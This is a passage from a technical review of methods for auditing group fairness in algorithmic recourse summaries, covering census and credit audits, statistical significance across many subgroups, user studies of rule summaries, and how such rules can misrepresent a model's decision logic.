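Kavouras and colleagues ran FACTS on a logistic regression model of the census data, with 10,205 affected people. One of the subgroups it reported was married people with full-time clerical jobs:

| | Share of all affected people of that sex | Action | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1.87% | Work overtime and move to an executive or managerial job | 72% |
| Women | 1.80% | "No recourses for this subgroup" | – |

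Under the "equal cost of effectiveness" definition with φ at 70%, the unfairness score was infinite because no action worked for at least 70% of the women. The program would print the same message even if an action worked for 69% of them. There are probably little more than a hundred men, so their 72% has a margin of error of about 8 points.

Whether FACTS prints "no recourses" also depends on which features the condition mentions. Another subgroup in the same audit also requires the person to be white and work for a private employer. Actions can now change the type of employer, and the combination of becoming self-employed, working overtime and taking a managerial job succeeds for 74.5% of the women. All the women in this narrower subgroup also belong to the wider one, for which FACTS printed "no recourses".

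FACTS still ranked the narrower subgroup first for bias against women under equal choice, because men had six more actions that reached the 70% threshold. Most of the men's actions were variations on longer hours and a better job, and worked for exactly 70% of the men, so a threshold of 71% would have removed them. Under equal effectiveness, the sexes differed by only 0.04 percentage points, and the same subgroup ranked 10,063rd out of 12,880.

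Kavouras and colleagues see such disagreements as evidence that the definitions capture different kinds of difficulty. They recommend equal cost of effectiveness to an organisation that can afford only a few measures, and equal choice where putting a cost on actions would be difficult or unethical. This is reasonable if the auditor picks the definition before seeing the rankings, because an auditor who has seen them all can find a definition to support almost any conclusion about a subgroup.

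The pattern across subgroups is better evidence than any single subgroup. Among the most unequal tenth of subgroups under equal effectiveness, 1,040 showed bias against women and 39 against men. But these subgroups overlap, so the same women are counted many times.

### Gender bias across a whole Pareto front

Chatzis and colleagues used SOGAR to audit a LightGBM model of the census data. The model gave an unfavourable output for 86.5% of women and 55.1% of men. Among people who had a high income, it correctly classified 90.4% of the men but only 79.2% of the women.

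The paper reports a disparate impact ratio of 0.64 and compares it with the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb for detecting discrimination in hiring. It gets 0.64 by dividing the men's rate of unfavourable outputs by the women's, but the rule normally compares favourable rates, which are 13.5% for women and 44.9% for men. Their ratio is 0.30, so the inequality is greater than the published ratio suggests.

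Chatzis and colleagues sent every affected person through every tree on the front, recorded the cost of each person's action and whether it failed, and averaged the results by sex.

| Average over all trees | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 0.116 | 0.094 |
| Share whose advice fails | 67.2% | 60.2% |
| Sum of the two | 0.788 | 0.696 |

The sum was higher for women in 96.4% of the trees. Among people whose records the search had not used, this figure was 95.9%, and the average gap shrank only from 0.093 to 0.081. The result is therefore unlikely to be specific to the people used to build the trees.

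The 96.4% is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the trees describe the same people and many probably share subgroups and actions. The averages also include many trees that nobody would use for advice, since the average tree fails for more than 60% of people. Where failure rates were low, the advice failed less often for women than for men, although its recourse cost was usually higher for women. Chatzis and colleagues note that GLOBE-CE and GLANCE produce summaries with these low failure rates, where the overall gap is narrowest, and would therefore understate the disparity. An auditor interested only in advice that works could just as well conclude that the gap is small among the summaries people would use.

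Every tree on the front shares actions between people, and sharing can create a gap between groups by itself. A gap across the whole front therefore need not reflect the model's decision boundary, although Chatzis and colleagues argue that it must, because it doesn't depend on how the auditor weighs cost against failures. Suppose a leaf contains 60 men who could all get a loan by asking for less money and 40 women who could all get one by finding a guarantor, at the same cost. Neither action works for the other sex. Recourse is equally easy for both groups, but if the leaf can have only one action, the best choice is the smaller loan, which works for every man and no woman. Men make up 56% of the affected people in the census audit, so the shared actions may suit them better.

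Comparing each person's own lowest-cost action would show how much of the gap remains when people don't have to share an action. Chatzis and colleagues warn that an auditor using SOGAR could confuse unequal representation in the data with bias in the model, and should not use it as the only test.

### A second audit, with the opposite result

In *FACEGroup*, Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues (2025) also audited a model of the census data, and by their main measures recourse was harder for men. Their method builds a graph in which each person in the data is a point. An arrow leads from one person to another if the change between their records is small and allowed. Age can go up but not down, and race can't change. A rejected person can aim for any approved person they can reach by following arrows. This keeps the advice close to states that real people have been in.

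The graph also determines the subgroups. A set of people forms its own subgroup if no arrows connect it to the rest. In the census data, the subgroups largely corresponded to race.

For each group, FACEGroup finds the smallest number of target records that lets every member reach at least one, and the lowest cost limit within which every member can do so. It also measures the area under the curve of coverage against cost for a given number of targets, which avoids choosing a single cost limit.

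| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Separate subgroups | 3 | 5 |
| Targets needed for everyone | 9 | 12 |
| Lowest maximum cost for everyone | 0.93 | 1.04 |
| Area under the curve, 5 targets (best possible = 1) | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Area under the curve, 9 targets | 0.90 | 0.89 |

Men needed more targets than women and had a higher maximum cost, but with only five targets they did slightly better. For both sexes, the Black subgroup needed the most targets (seven for women, four for men) and had the highest maximum cost. Women's targets often required a change in relationship status, while men's more often required changes in education and occupation.

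These comparisons may reflect the makeup of the sample more than the model's behavior. The published coverage percentages are consistent with a sample of 65 women and 438 men. A larger group tends to need more targets, and its worst-off member tends to be further from approval, so men could score worse on both measures even if the model treated the sexes alike. Each separate subgroup also needs at least one target, so men need at least five regardless of how difficult recourse is for them. The same doubt applies to the Black subgroups, which were apparently also the largest. This is surprising because most people in the census data are white.

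Fragkathoulas and colleagues also left out anyone with no reachable target. Women would make up only 13% of a sample of that size, compared with 44% of the affected people in Chatzis and colleagues' audit. If many women were left out because they had no route to a high-income prediction, the comparison excluded the women with the worst recourse.

### When the method makes the difference

In *Fair Recourse for All*, Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026) argue that the method of explanation can itself treat people unequally. In their example, two applicants have similar finances, but one is told to earn 10,000 more, while the other is told to find a co-signer and improve their credit score.

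Their experiments provide good evidence for this. On the same models, they ran three standard methods for explaining individual decisions and recorded how often the advice worked for each of two groups. The groups were defined by race in the census data and by gender in SSL, a data set of criminal justice risk scores.

| Method | Census: group 1, group 2 | SSL: group 1, group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| NiCE | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
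| DiCE | 100%, 100% | 91.5%, 95.9% |
| Prototype-guided | 53.8%, 37.5% | 71.8%, 40.1% |

An auditor who used only the prototype-guided method on SSL would find a gap of 32 points. NiCE found a working change for every person in both groups, so the gap can't mean that the model left the second group without recourse. With DiCE, the second group did slightly better.

Ezzeddine and colleagues try to generate equal recourse instead of auditing for it. They first train the model to treat the groups similarly, which reduces the difference in favourable rates in the census data to 6 points. A reinforcement learning program then searches by trial and error for up to five shared actions. Depending on the version, its reward rises when it helps more people or offers more working actions, and falls for differences between the groups and for large changes.

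On the census data, the two groups' success rates differed by at most 1.4 percentage points. The largest gap in any test was 11.1 points, in one cluster of a data set on Alzheimer's disease, where the actions worked for 79.4% of one sex and 90.5% of the other. Both sexes still had the same number of actions to choose from.

These results show that equal advice is often possible, but such advice is no use for an audit. The program selects actions that make the groups' results similar, so their similarity is not evidence about the model. For a related reason, Ezzeddine and colleagues train the model for fairness first. They want to avoid "fairwashing", where fair-looking explanations conceal an unfair model.

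### From different rules to a biased model

In the German credit summary at the start of the report, unemployed foreign workers seemed to need to change more than other unemployed men. The simplest check is to take foreign workers who are unemployed, have critical loans and have no guarantor, apply the change recommended to the other men, and count how many the model approves. If the change works equally often for both groups, the rules differ because AReS selected different examples or because the groups usually start from different states. FACTS includes this check by testing the same action on both groups.

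If the change works less often for foreign workers, the difference is real for these people, but something in their records other than foreign-worker status may cause it. For example, they may have shorter job histories, which the model may penalise in everyone. The auditor can compare people with similar job histories, or change only the foreign-worker entry in each record and run the model again. The second test detects whether the model uses that entry directly, but not whether it uses other features that stand in for it.

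The summary can show how large the burden on foreign workers is, but not whether a gap due to shorter job histories is unfair. A lender might defend the gap as a difference in risk, while a critic might reply that foreign workers face a heavier burden whatever the reason.

### Small groups and thousands of comparisons

Even a real difference in the sample may be due to chance. If an action works for a share *p* of *n* people, the usual 95% margin of error is about

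1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

A success rate of 90% among 30 people has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. If another group of 30 has a rate of 80%, the 10-point difference has a margin of about 18 points. This makes it equally weak evidence of bias and of fairness, because the true difference could be zero or well over 20 points.

*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) builds fairness measures from hypothesis tests to account for uncertainty in estimates for small groups. Its experiments suggest that these measures encourage developers to collect more data.

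FACTS includes one test of this kind. It treats two groups of sizes *n*₀ and *n*₁ as equal if the largest gap between their effectiveness-cost distributions is below

√(−ln(α/2) × (*n*₀ + *n*₁) / (2*n*₀*n*₁)),

where α is usually 0.05. But the rankings use the raw gaps, so tiny subgroups can come out on top. In the COMPAS data, one of the subgroups tied for first under equal choice consisted of defendants aged 25 to 45 with a misdemeanour charge and 10 to 15 earlier offences. Seven actions worked for at least 70% of the white defendants and only four for the Black defendants. The printed percentages fit two white and six Black defendants. For groups of this size, the formula gives 1.11, and since no gap can exceed 1, the test could never detect bias. FACTS nevertheless ranked the subgroup third under the trade-off definition, with a gap of 0.5.

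Searching for the worst subgroup can also produce false positives. If the model treated men and women identically and an auditor tested all 12,880 census subgroups at the 5% level, about 644 would look biased by chance. The simplest correction divides 5% by the number of tests. For a subgroup of 50 men and 50 women, this raises the gap required by the FACTS formula from 27 points to 51.

Some findings remain significant after a correction, or nearly so. Among salespeople aged 41 to 50, moving to a managerial job worked for 40% of the men, while no action worked for more than 7% of the women. The percentages are consistent with groups of 78 men and 72 women. For groups of that size, an ordinary test of two proportions gives a probability of about three in a million that a difference this large would arise by chance. The correction requires about four in a million, so this result is right at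 the limit. Under equal effectiveness, 274 subgroups had even larger gaps, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

Dividing by the number of tests is often too strict, because many subgroups contain the same people. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) instead use the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data to see how much the results vary, to obtain margins that hold for all subgroups at once. An auditor can then flag groups for which a model performs badly and certify those for which it performs well. The method was developed for differences in model performance, but it works with nearly any performance measure, so an auditor could probably apply it to the success rate of a fixed action. If the auditor also used the data to choose the action, testing it on a fresh sample would be safer.

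Checking every subgroup is impractical. With 20 yes-or-no features, each of which a condition can require, exclude or ignore, there are about 3.5 billion possible conditions. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) proved that finding unfairly treated subgroups is as hard as a general learning problem. Researchers believe that problem is intractable for all but the simplest kinds of subgroup, as *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) explains. The 2017 paper uses "gerrymandering" to mean bias that disappears when an auditor looks only at broad groups. For example, an action might work for all Black men and white women but for no white men or Black women. If the four groups are the same size, it works for half of each sex and half of each race.

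Kavouras and colleagues say that FACTS can find such cases if the user sets the frequency threshold low enough. At their setting of 1%, it ignores a job held by 5% of affected men and 0.8% of affected women, even if the women in that job have no recourse. Mining each sex separately protects a small group from being lost among a large one. When they audited the census data by race, however, they combined everyone who was not white into one group, so the audit couldn't detect a problem that affected only one minority.

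A lower threshold would bring more of these people into the audit, but it would also add subgroups like the one with two white defendants. For very small minorities, an auditor may have to collect more records, or specify the group in advance and run one test instead of thousands.

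## Do readers draw the right conclusions from the rules?

A reader can draw the wrong conclusion from a recourse summary even when every row is correct. Most tests of these methods run the rules on a model and count approvals, which shows whether the advice works but not how a loan manager would interpret it. *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (Warren, Keane and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2021 review that found only about 7% of counterfactual methods had been tested directly with users.

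### Finding a planted bias with AReS

To test whether people could find a deliberate bias in a model, Rawal and Lakkaraju wrote a short set of bail rules by hand and used it as the model. Under these rules, defendants who were not white had to change two features, such as finding a job and acquiring property, to get a favourable decision, while white defendants had to change only one.

Twenty-one people took part online after a short tutorial. Some saw the AReS summary, arranged by race, and the others saw individual advice from AR-LIME, averaged within each racial group. All were asked whether the model was biased against a racial group (yes, no, or hard to determine), and those who said yes described the bias in their own words. Two evaluators marked the descriptions, and Rawal and Lakkaraju excluded one response on which the evaluators disagreed.

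Of the readers who saw AReS, 90% detected the bias and 70% described it correctly. Of those who saw averaged advice, 20% detected the bias and none described it correctly. The other 80% said it was hard to determine whether there was bias.

Rawal and Lakkaraju then introduced racial biases into a neural network and a logistic regression model by trial and error, and repeated the study with 36 new participants. The published percentages fit the following numbers of readers:

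| Model | Readers per format | Detected the bias: AReS, averages | Described it correctly: AReS, averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 10 | 9, 2 | 7, 0 |
| Neural network | 9 | 8, 4 | 5, 1 |
| Logistic regression | 9 | 8, 8 | 6, 4 |

Warren and colleagues question whether the first study had enough participants to show a statistically significant difference. It did by an exact test, because a detection gap this large would arise only about 0.5% of the time if the two formats were equally good. The result for the neural network is much weaker, because its gap would arise by chance about 13% of the time.

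For logistic regression, AReS had no advantage in detection. This may be because AR-LIME's linear approximations suit a linear model, and because people rejected by such a model often need to change the same features, so averaging distorts their advice less.

A conference reviewer of Rawal and Lakkaraju's paper doubted that the first comparison was fair, because the planted bias had almost the same two-level form as the explanations AReS produces. The objection is strong because AReS recovered the hand-written rules exactly, so its readers were in effect looking at the model itself. Real models rarely match AReS's format so closely, and for some of them its advice doesn't work for most people. The first study therefore shows that people can spot a bias in an accurate list of rules, but not that AReS would produce an accurate list for a real model. The follow-up is a fairer test because neither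 of its models consists of such rules, and the advantage was smaller there.

Another weakness is that every model in these studies was biased, so a reader who suspects bias everywhere would have scored 100% on detection. Measuring false alarms would require showing some participants an unbiased model. Participants' descriptions of the bias are better evidence because they are much harder to get right by guessing.

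### Harder rules for women, higher costs for men

Ley and colleagues ran a similar study with 24 people who had a background in AI and some knowledge of explanation methods. Half saw explanations from AReS and half from GLOBE-CE, and each person judged two models. Seven people still got a question about the basic concepts wrong after a short tutorial. Ley and colleagues excluded them and evened out the groups, which left eight people for each method.

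The first model was a decision tree with the rules below. Each feature that a person has to change adds 1 to the cost.

| Rejected people | Rule | Cost | Share of the rejected people of that sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | If no job and no property, then get both | 2 | 90% |
| Men | If no healthcare, then get healthcare | 1 | 10% |
| Women | If no job, no property and no savings, then get all three | 3 | 10% |
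| Women | If no healthcare, then get healthcare | 1 | 90% |

Without the last column, the model looks harder on women. The healthcare rule is the same for both sexes, but the other rule asks women for savings as well as a job and property. Yet 90% of rejected women already meet that demand and lack only healthcare, while 90% of rejected men have healthcare but need a job and property. If the remaining tenth of each sex needs the other rule, the mean costs are

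women: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2

men: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9.

On average, then, the rejected men have to change more than the rejected women.

Both groups of readers saw the same rules, but the GLOBE-CE group also saw each rule's cost and the share of people it applied to. Seven of the eight readers in each group said there was a bias. All seven in the GLOBE-CE group described it correctly, but none in the AReS group did.

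A difference this large would arise by chance only about 0.1% of the time, and the cause is unusually clear because the two versions differed only in the added figures. The shares probably mattered most, since readers could count the changes in each rule for themselves. The result supports printing these figures but not preferring GLOBE-CE, because a program can just as easily count how many people each AReS rule applies to.

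It is debatable whether the AReS readers were wrong. They were asked whether there was bias in the rules they saw, and those rules do require more of women. Ley and colleagues class this as a bias of the model and reserve "recourse bias" for a difference in average cost, which here is higher for men. Both differences are real, and an auditor would want to know about both, but a reader who sees just the rules can discover only the first.

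### How a poor summary creates or hides a bias

For the second model, Ley and colleagues added an invented foreign-worker feature to the HELOC credit data and made recourse more costly for foreign workers. Because the model was a linear support vector machine, they could calculate the lowest possible cost of recourse, and GLOBE-CE's costs came close to it. Five of GLOBE-CE's eight readers detected the bias, and four described it correctly. Only one AReS reader detected it, and none described it correctly.

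This result is less convincing than the first. Chance would produce a gap this large about 12% of the time for detection and 8% of the time for descriptions. The GLOBE-CE readers also had charts comparing the two groups' costs, so the charts may have helped them as much as the better costs did.

Ley and colleagues think the AReS readers had difficulty because its costs were further from the minimum. They argue that a summary supports accurate conclusions about a model only if it is as effective as possible at the lowest possible average cost. Otherwise, a reader may see a bias that does not exist or miss one that does. The table gives their four cases, with invented costs for two groups, A and B.

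| Fault in the summary | Lowest possible mean cost: A, B | Mean cost in the summary: A, B | What a reader would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needlessly costly advice for B | 2, 2 | 2, 4 | Bias against B, though there is none |
| Needlessly costly advice for A | 2, 4 | 4, 4 | No bias, though B is worse off |
| Helps only the easiest cases in A | 2, 2 | 1, 2 | Bias against B, though there is none |
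| Helps only the easiest cases in B | 2, 4 | 2, 2 | No bias, though B is worse off |

The last two rows are possible because a mean over successes leaves out the people whom the summary fails to help.

Another conference reviewer asked whether AReS's errors always lean towards showing bias or can also hide clear bias. These cases also show that, in principle, the errors can do either.

The standard that Ley and colleagues set is stricter than some comparisons need. If a summary's costs are twice the minimum for both groups, the group that is worse off still looks worse off. But an auditor can't tell whether the errors are equal without knowing the minimum. Low effectiveness is easy to see if the summary reports it, but an auditor can't tell whether high costs come from needlessly costly advice or from a strict model. The average cost of individual advice would give the auditor something to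 compare with, and Ley and colleagues propose it as a demanding baseline for future tests. They also recommend testing the direction of change found for one group on the other, much as FACTS tests the same action on both.

### What to print beside each rule

Every rule in a summary should appear with the share of the group's affected people to whom it applies and its success rate among them. The two-sex example shows why the share matters. The success rate matters too. If the healthcare rule worked for only half of the women who followed it, the mean cost over all the women advised would still be 1.2, but 45% of the rejected women would get healthcare and be rejected again. A reader who saw only the costs and shares would conclude that women had the easier route.

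The share has to be calculated among the rejected people in that group, not among everyone in the data. If the model rejected 900 men and 100 women, the women's healthcare rule would apply to only 9% of all rejected people and look like a minor exception, even though nine in ten rejected women needed it. Also printing the number of people would show readers when a percentage is based on only a few cases.

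These figures may matter more than the choice between a list of rules and a tree. Kanamori and colleagues used data on employees who might leave their jobs to compare how well people understood AReS and the trees from their own method. Readers were 95% accurate with AReS and took 785 seconds on average, while with the tree they were 100% accurate and took 674 seconds. Accuracy was high with both formats, and the times varied so much (the standard deviation for the tree was 392 seconds) that the difference in speed is weak evidence that either format is better.

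### Readers without technical training

Warren and colleagues ran the largest test of shared explanations, with 207 members of the public. The idea came from dairy farmers trying out a program that predicts udder infections. When several similar cows were at risk, the farmers wanted one explanation for all of them, because they could learn more from it about the pattern of illness in the herd.

For the experiment, Warren and colleagues used a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Participants guessed the model's output for 40 people, and after each guess they saw the right answer and an explanation. They then guessed for 40 more people without any help. There were three versions of the explanations:

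- **Individual:** each person had their own target. Tom would have earned over $50,000 if he had worked 50 hours a week, Mary if she had worked 62, and Joe if he had worked 45.
- **Shared:** similar people had the same target, such as 50 hours a week for all three.
- **Shared with a hint:** participants also learned that the person belonged to a group with similar characteristics.

In the second half, participants guessed correctly 81.6% of the time after individual explanations, 83.9% after shared ones, and 83.2% after shared ones with a hint. The type of explanation had no significant overall effect on accuracy, confidence, satisfaction or trust.

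Warren and colleagues nevertheless conclude that shared explanations bring "modest but definite improvements" in understanding. They rely on a test for a rising trend from individual explanations to shared explanations to shared explanations with a hint. The trend was significant for accuracy (*p* = 0.013), but average accuracy was slightly lower with the hint than without it. The test also ranks the three versions on each of the 40 questions, so it gives little evidence of whether the benefit would appear with different readers.

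Participants were already correct about 80% of the time in the first half, so a benefit may have been hard to detect. All three groups improved in the second half, but everyone had received explanations and correct answers, so practice alone could explain the improvement.

Participants tended to be more accurate on sets of similar people whose members happened to appear close together, especially when they also had the hint (a correlation of −0.69 between the gaps and accuracy). A recourse summary puts similar people together by design, which should help readers. But with only eight sets, the correlation falls just short of significance.

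Warren and colleagues' study is only indirect evidence about recourse summaries, because its participants saw one person at a time instead of a table of rules and predicted incomes instead of comparing groups. Ley and colleagues' participants did compare groups, but all 16 already knew about AI. A loan manager probably knows more about credit than Warren and colleagues' participants and less about explanation methods than Ley and colleagues', so neither result applies directly to loan managers.

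More recent user studies concern explanations for individuals. VanNostrand (2024) tested 252 people without technical training on single target values and on target ranges, which T-CREx uses. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) had 167 people rate explanations for qualities such as plausibility and sufficient detail. Such ratings can't show whether readers understood a model correctly, since a misleading summary may seem clear.

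In a pilot study with 20 online workers, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) found that participants preferred the explanation closest to the original record in only 64% of cases. After a further study, the researchers built a model of how people weigh up their options, which predicted the preferred explanation 84% of the time. If people's idea of an easy change differs this often from the usual measures, someone reading a rule summary can correctly interpret its figures for how hard each change is and still misjudge which group has the harder task.

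## What do the rules reveal about a model's decision logic, and what do they leave out?

A loan manager can understand every figure in a summary and still mistake the rules for a description of how the model decides. Suppose the rule for renters is "raise income to £50,000", with a success rate of 90%. This means only that when a program changed the income of the rejected renters in a sample to £50,000, and nothing else, the model's output became favourable for nine in ten of them.

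Even a success rate of 100% doesn't imply that low income caused the rejections, that these renters must earn more to get a loan, or that the people who did get loans got them because of their income.

### Two models with the same rule

Suppose model A approves anyone with an income of at least £50,000, and model B approves anyone with an income of at least £50,000 or savings of at least £20,000.

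| Applicant | Income | Savings | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 3 | Rejected | Rejected |
| 2 | 45 | 6 | Rejected | Rejected |
| 3 | 47 | 1 | Rejected | Rejected |
| 4 | 40 | 25 | Rejected | Approved |
| 5 | 60 | 4 | Approved | Approved |
| 6 | 55 | 30 | Approved | Approved |

"Raise income to 50" works for all four people whom model A rejects and all three whom model B rejects. With model B, "raise savings to 20" would also work for all three, but their savings would have to rise by a total of 50, while the income rule requires a total increase of 16. A method that minimizes the total change therefore picks the income rule for both models.

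All three conclusions are wrong for model B, which rejects applicants 1 to 3 because they have neither enough income nor enough savings. They could get a loan without a raise, and the model already approves applicant 4, who has an income of 40.

The two models reject different numbers of people, but an auditor with only one summary can't compare the numbers. Without applicant 4 in the data, both models would reject the same number of people.

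A perfect score doesn't show that the rules match the model either. Rawal and Lakkaraju wrote a set of bail rules by hand, and AReS was 100% effective on them. They could tell that it had recovered the rules exactly only because they already knew the model. The income rule is also 100% effective for model B, but it misses half of that model.

Further tests can separate the two models:

| Test | Model A | Model B |
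|---|---|---|
| Raise every rejected applicant's income to 50 | Approves everyone | Approves everyone |
| Search again with income changes forbidden | Nothing works | "Raise savings to 20" works for everyone |
| Lower every approved applicant's income to 40 | Rejects everyone | Rejects only applicant 5 |

The second test is easy to run with any method that lets the auditor mark features as fixed, as SOGAR does. The third test shows whether income matters for approved people, whom a recourse summary leaves out.

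A rule can also include a change that does nothing. "Raise income to 50 and find a guarantor" works for everyone model A rejects, although model A ignores guarantors. SOGAR's cost function doesn't discourage this, because adding a smaller, useless change doesn't raise the cost. An auditor can find useless changes by undoing each change in the rule separately and checking whether the success rate falls.

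Some model owners may prefer explanations that are true but incomplete. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) counts an explanation as faithful if it reveals one real reason for a decision, even if there are others. It proposes a way for companies to give such explanations while disclosing little about a proprietary model.

### Rules that describe the outputs

A descriptive rule set can reveal the savings route because it also covers approved people. Lakkaraju, Caruana and colleagues use a descriptive format called a two-level decision set. For model B, its rules could be "if income is at least 50, approve", "if savings are at least 20, approve" and "if income is below 50 and savings are below 20, reject". Readers can read each rule on its own, whereas in a chain of "else if" rules they have to remember all the earlier ones.

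Descriptive rules can also mislead. If only ten of 1,000 applicants got a loan through savings alone, the rules "if income is at least 50, approve; otherwise reject" would match model B's output for 99% of people. A method that favours short rule sets might return these rules without adding one for savings.

Correlated features can also make a rule misleading. Suppose nearly everyone who earns 50 or more has a degree and hardly anyone else does. The rule "If degree, approve" would then describe model A's outputs well, even though model A ignores education. Adding a degree to the rejected applicants' records would expose the mistake, because the model would still reject them all.

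The two formats work well together because descriptive rules suggest which features to try, and edited records show whether changing those features affects the output. With model B, an auditor who saw the savings rule could raise savings to 20 in every rejected record and find that this reverses every rejection.

Gagliardi, Alfeo and colleagues (2025), in *Region-aware Minimal Counterfactual Rules for Model-agnostic Explainable Classification*, combine elements of both formats. Their method, RaMiCo, uses edited records to describe a model's logic for people with any output. It works in four steps:

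1. Choose some records with one output and, for each of them, several records with a different output.
2. Copy one feature value at a time from the second record into the first, and run the model.
3. Keep the changes that alter the output.
4. Group these changes by feature and by the old and new outputs, and average the values in each group.

RaMiCo starts from approved people as well as rejected ones, so it also produces rules for losing a loan. For example, model B rejects applicant 5 if their income is changed to that of applicant 1.

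| Rule set | Question it answers | Records it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Recourse summary | Which changes would get rejected people approved? | Rejected people, edited |
| Two-level decision set | Whom does the model approve, and whom does it reject? | Everyone, unedited |
| RaMiCo | Which single changes alter the output, in either direction? | People with each output, edited |

Gagliardi and colleagues tested how much of a model's logic RaMiCo recovers by applying it to decision trees, whose logic can be read directly. They measured the share of each tree's leaves for which RaMiCo had found a rule with the same feature change. At the most thorough setting, this share was 94% and 90% on two small data sets about paper-making machinery, 77% on car evaluations, 46% on telecoms customers and 39% on the census data.

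In tests on neural networks and XGBoost models, applying RaMiCo's rules to a record changed the output as predicted 74% of the time on average, compared with 70% for rules from a surrogate tree and 61% for LORE. (Guidotti, who led the work on LORE, is also an author of the RaMiCo paper.) On the telecoms data, all three methods were right less than half the time, even though the test used the models' own training records.

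### Beyond the records in the test

Readers also tend to assume that a rule holds for records the program never tried. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in the bank. She learns that a balance of $14,000 would get her a loan, so she plans to earn $5,000 more a year and save it for two years. She assumes that a higher income can't count against her and that the explanation will still hold when she is 34. She may also assume that the same change would work for people like her. All three assumptions can be false if the model's decision boundary is complicated enough.

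A recourse rule partly tests the last assumption, because the program applies the same change to everyone in a subgroup and counts the successes. It doesn't test the other two. If the program tried only an income of 50, the success rate doesn't show whether an income of 60 would also work.

Günther and colleagues propose that the provider of an explanation should also state its limits on an "explanation card". In their example, which uses a decision tree trained on a version of the German credit data, the applicant is advised to save 100 marks. Saving more does no harm, but the advice may fail if the applicant opens a checking account or changes jobs. Housing makes no difference. A card like this would be useful for each recourse rule. The owner of a small tree could read the limits directly from the model, but an auditor with only black-box access would have to look for them by testing more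 records.

The limits matter because a few tested records leave a complex model's behaviour elsewhere almost completely open. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, made this precise. Let *F* be the set of models that the reader considers possible, for example all decision trees. Learning the output for one person narrows this to *F*_predict, the models that give that output. An explanation narrows it further to *F*_explain, the models that also fit the explanation. The explanation is informative if, for large enough random samples *S* of other records,

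P(*F*_explain allows fewer combinations of outputs on *S* than *F*_predict does) > 0.

If the reader knows only that the model is a decision tree of unknown depth, a counterfactual explanation isn't informative unless it is guaranteed to be the closest one. A deep enough tree can put the counterfactual record in a tiny leaf of its own and still give any outputs on the sample. The same holds for any finite number of counterfactuals and for a descriptive rule with exceptions. These explanations become informative if the reader knows a limit on the tree's depth.

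These theorems are about explanations for individuals, but the same reasoning applies to a success rate, because it is also based on outputs for a finite number of edited records. However, the theorems concern what a reader can rule out with certainty, which is a very strict standard. A success rate can still be good evidence of how often a change works, though it is weak evidence of why. If a rule works for 90% of 1,000 randomly chosen rejected renters whose records weren't used to choose it, it would work for about 88% to 92% of all such renters, however complicated the model is.

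A closest counterfactual is informative because every record closer to the person must have the unfavourable output. Suppose a seventh applicant earns 35 and has savings of 19. The closest change that works for this applicant is earning 15 more under model A, but saving just 1 more under model B. A list of everyone's closest changes would show that saving more can also change model B's decision, whereas the shared income rule would hide this while still working for everyone.

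Slack and colleagues showed in 2021 that a developer can train a model so that counterfactual audits of it are misleading. This is probably hard to detect, since Günther and colleagues, citing a 2024 paper by Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, report that explanations of individual decisions are hard to audit afterwards.

### Different summaries of one model

Even a model that wasn't designed to mislead has no single correct summary. Chatzis and colleagues computed a Pareto front of 4,142 trees for one census model, so a user who picks one tree can't assume that the model itself uses that tree's subgroups.

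The rules RaMiCo finds depend on whether it chooses records near the decision boundary, records typical of each output, or random records. Gagliardi and colleagues compared these three methods in pairs, and in every pair more than 30% of the rules from one method were missing from the other. On the census data, 73% of the rules from random records were missing from those found near the boundary. RaMiCo therefore combines all three methods.

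A method can score about the same on every fold and still produce different rules. For the LightGBM model of the employee data, the sum of SOGAR's cost and failure rate had a standard deviation of only 0.02 across ten folds. But two trees can have the same score even if one's rule for renters is to borrow less and the other's is to find a guarantor.

An auditor can check the rules by repeating the search on random resamples of the data and counting how often each subgroup gets each kind of advice. If renters are told to borrow less in 19 of 20 runs, the advice is stable. If they are told this in only 11 runs and told to find a guarantor in the other nine, the auditor should report both. Rawal and Lakkaraju recommend also varying the lists of candidate conditions. But agreement between runs doesn't rule out other ways to change the decision, since the search could return the income rule for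 model B every time. At least one run should therefore forbid the most common change.

### Records that resemble nobody

A rule can create an implausible record, for example by changing "unemployed" to "employed" but leaving the applicant's job type as "none". The model still returns an output for this record, but it was trained on few like it, if any, and will rarely receive one. A rule that changes the decision on such records therefore reveals little about how the model treats real applicants. Several methods produce implausible records. In *CEL*'s comparison of AReS, GLOBE-CE and GLANCE, those from AReS were the least plausible.

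RaMiCo uses an isolation forest to give each rule a plausibility score. This algorithm repeatedly splits the data at random, and unusual records end up alone after only a few splits. Gagliardi and colleagues rescale the result so that 0 matches the most ordinary record in the data and 1 the most unusual. In their tests on decision trees, the average score ranged from 0.39 to 0.60, depending on the data set and settings.

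Gagliardi and colleagues interpret a score of about 0.5 as typical of the data, but this is doubtful because 0.5 is just halfway between the two extremes. If a few records are very unusual, most real records may score far lower. A better comparison is the share of real records at least as unusual as the edited one. They also argue that changing one feature at a time limits the number of strange records, but the unemployed applicant's record became strange after a single change.

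An auditor can use these scores to recalculate a rule's success rate without the most unusual edited records. Suppose a rule works for 90 of 100 people, but 40 of the edited records are more unusual than almost any real one. If the rule works for all 40 of these, it works for only 50 of the other 60, and its success rate falls from 90% to 83%.

### Hidden thresholds and interactions

Bins can hide where a model's decision changes. If the real income threshold is 47 and the bins are 40–50 and 50–60, a rule that moves people into the upper bin works for everyone, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the threshold is 50.

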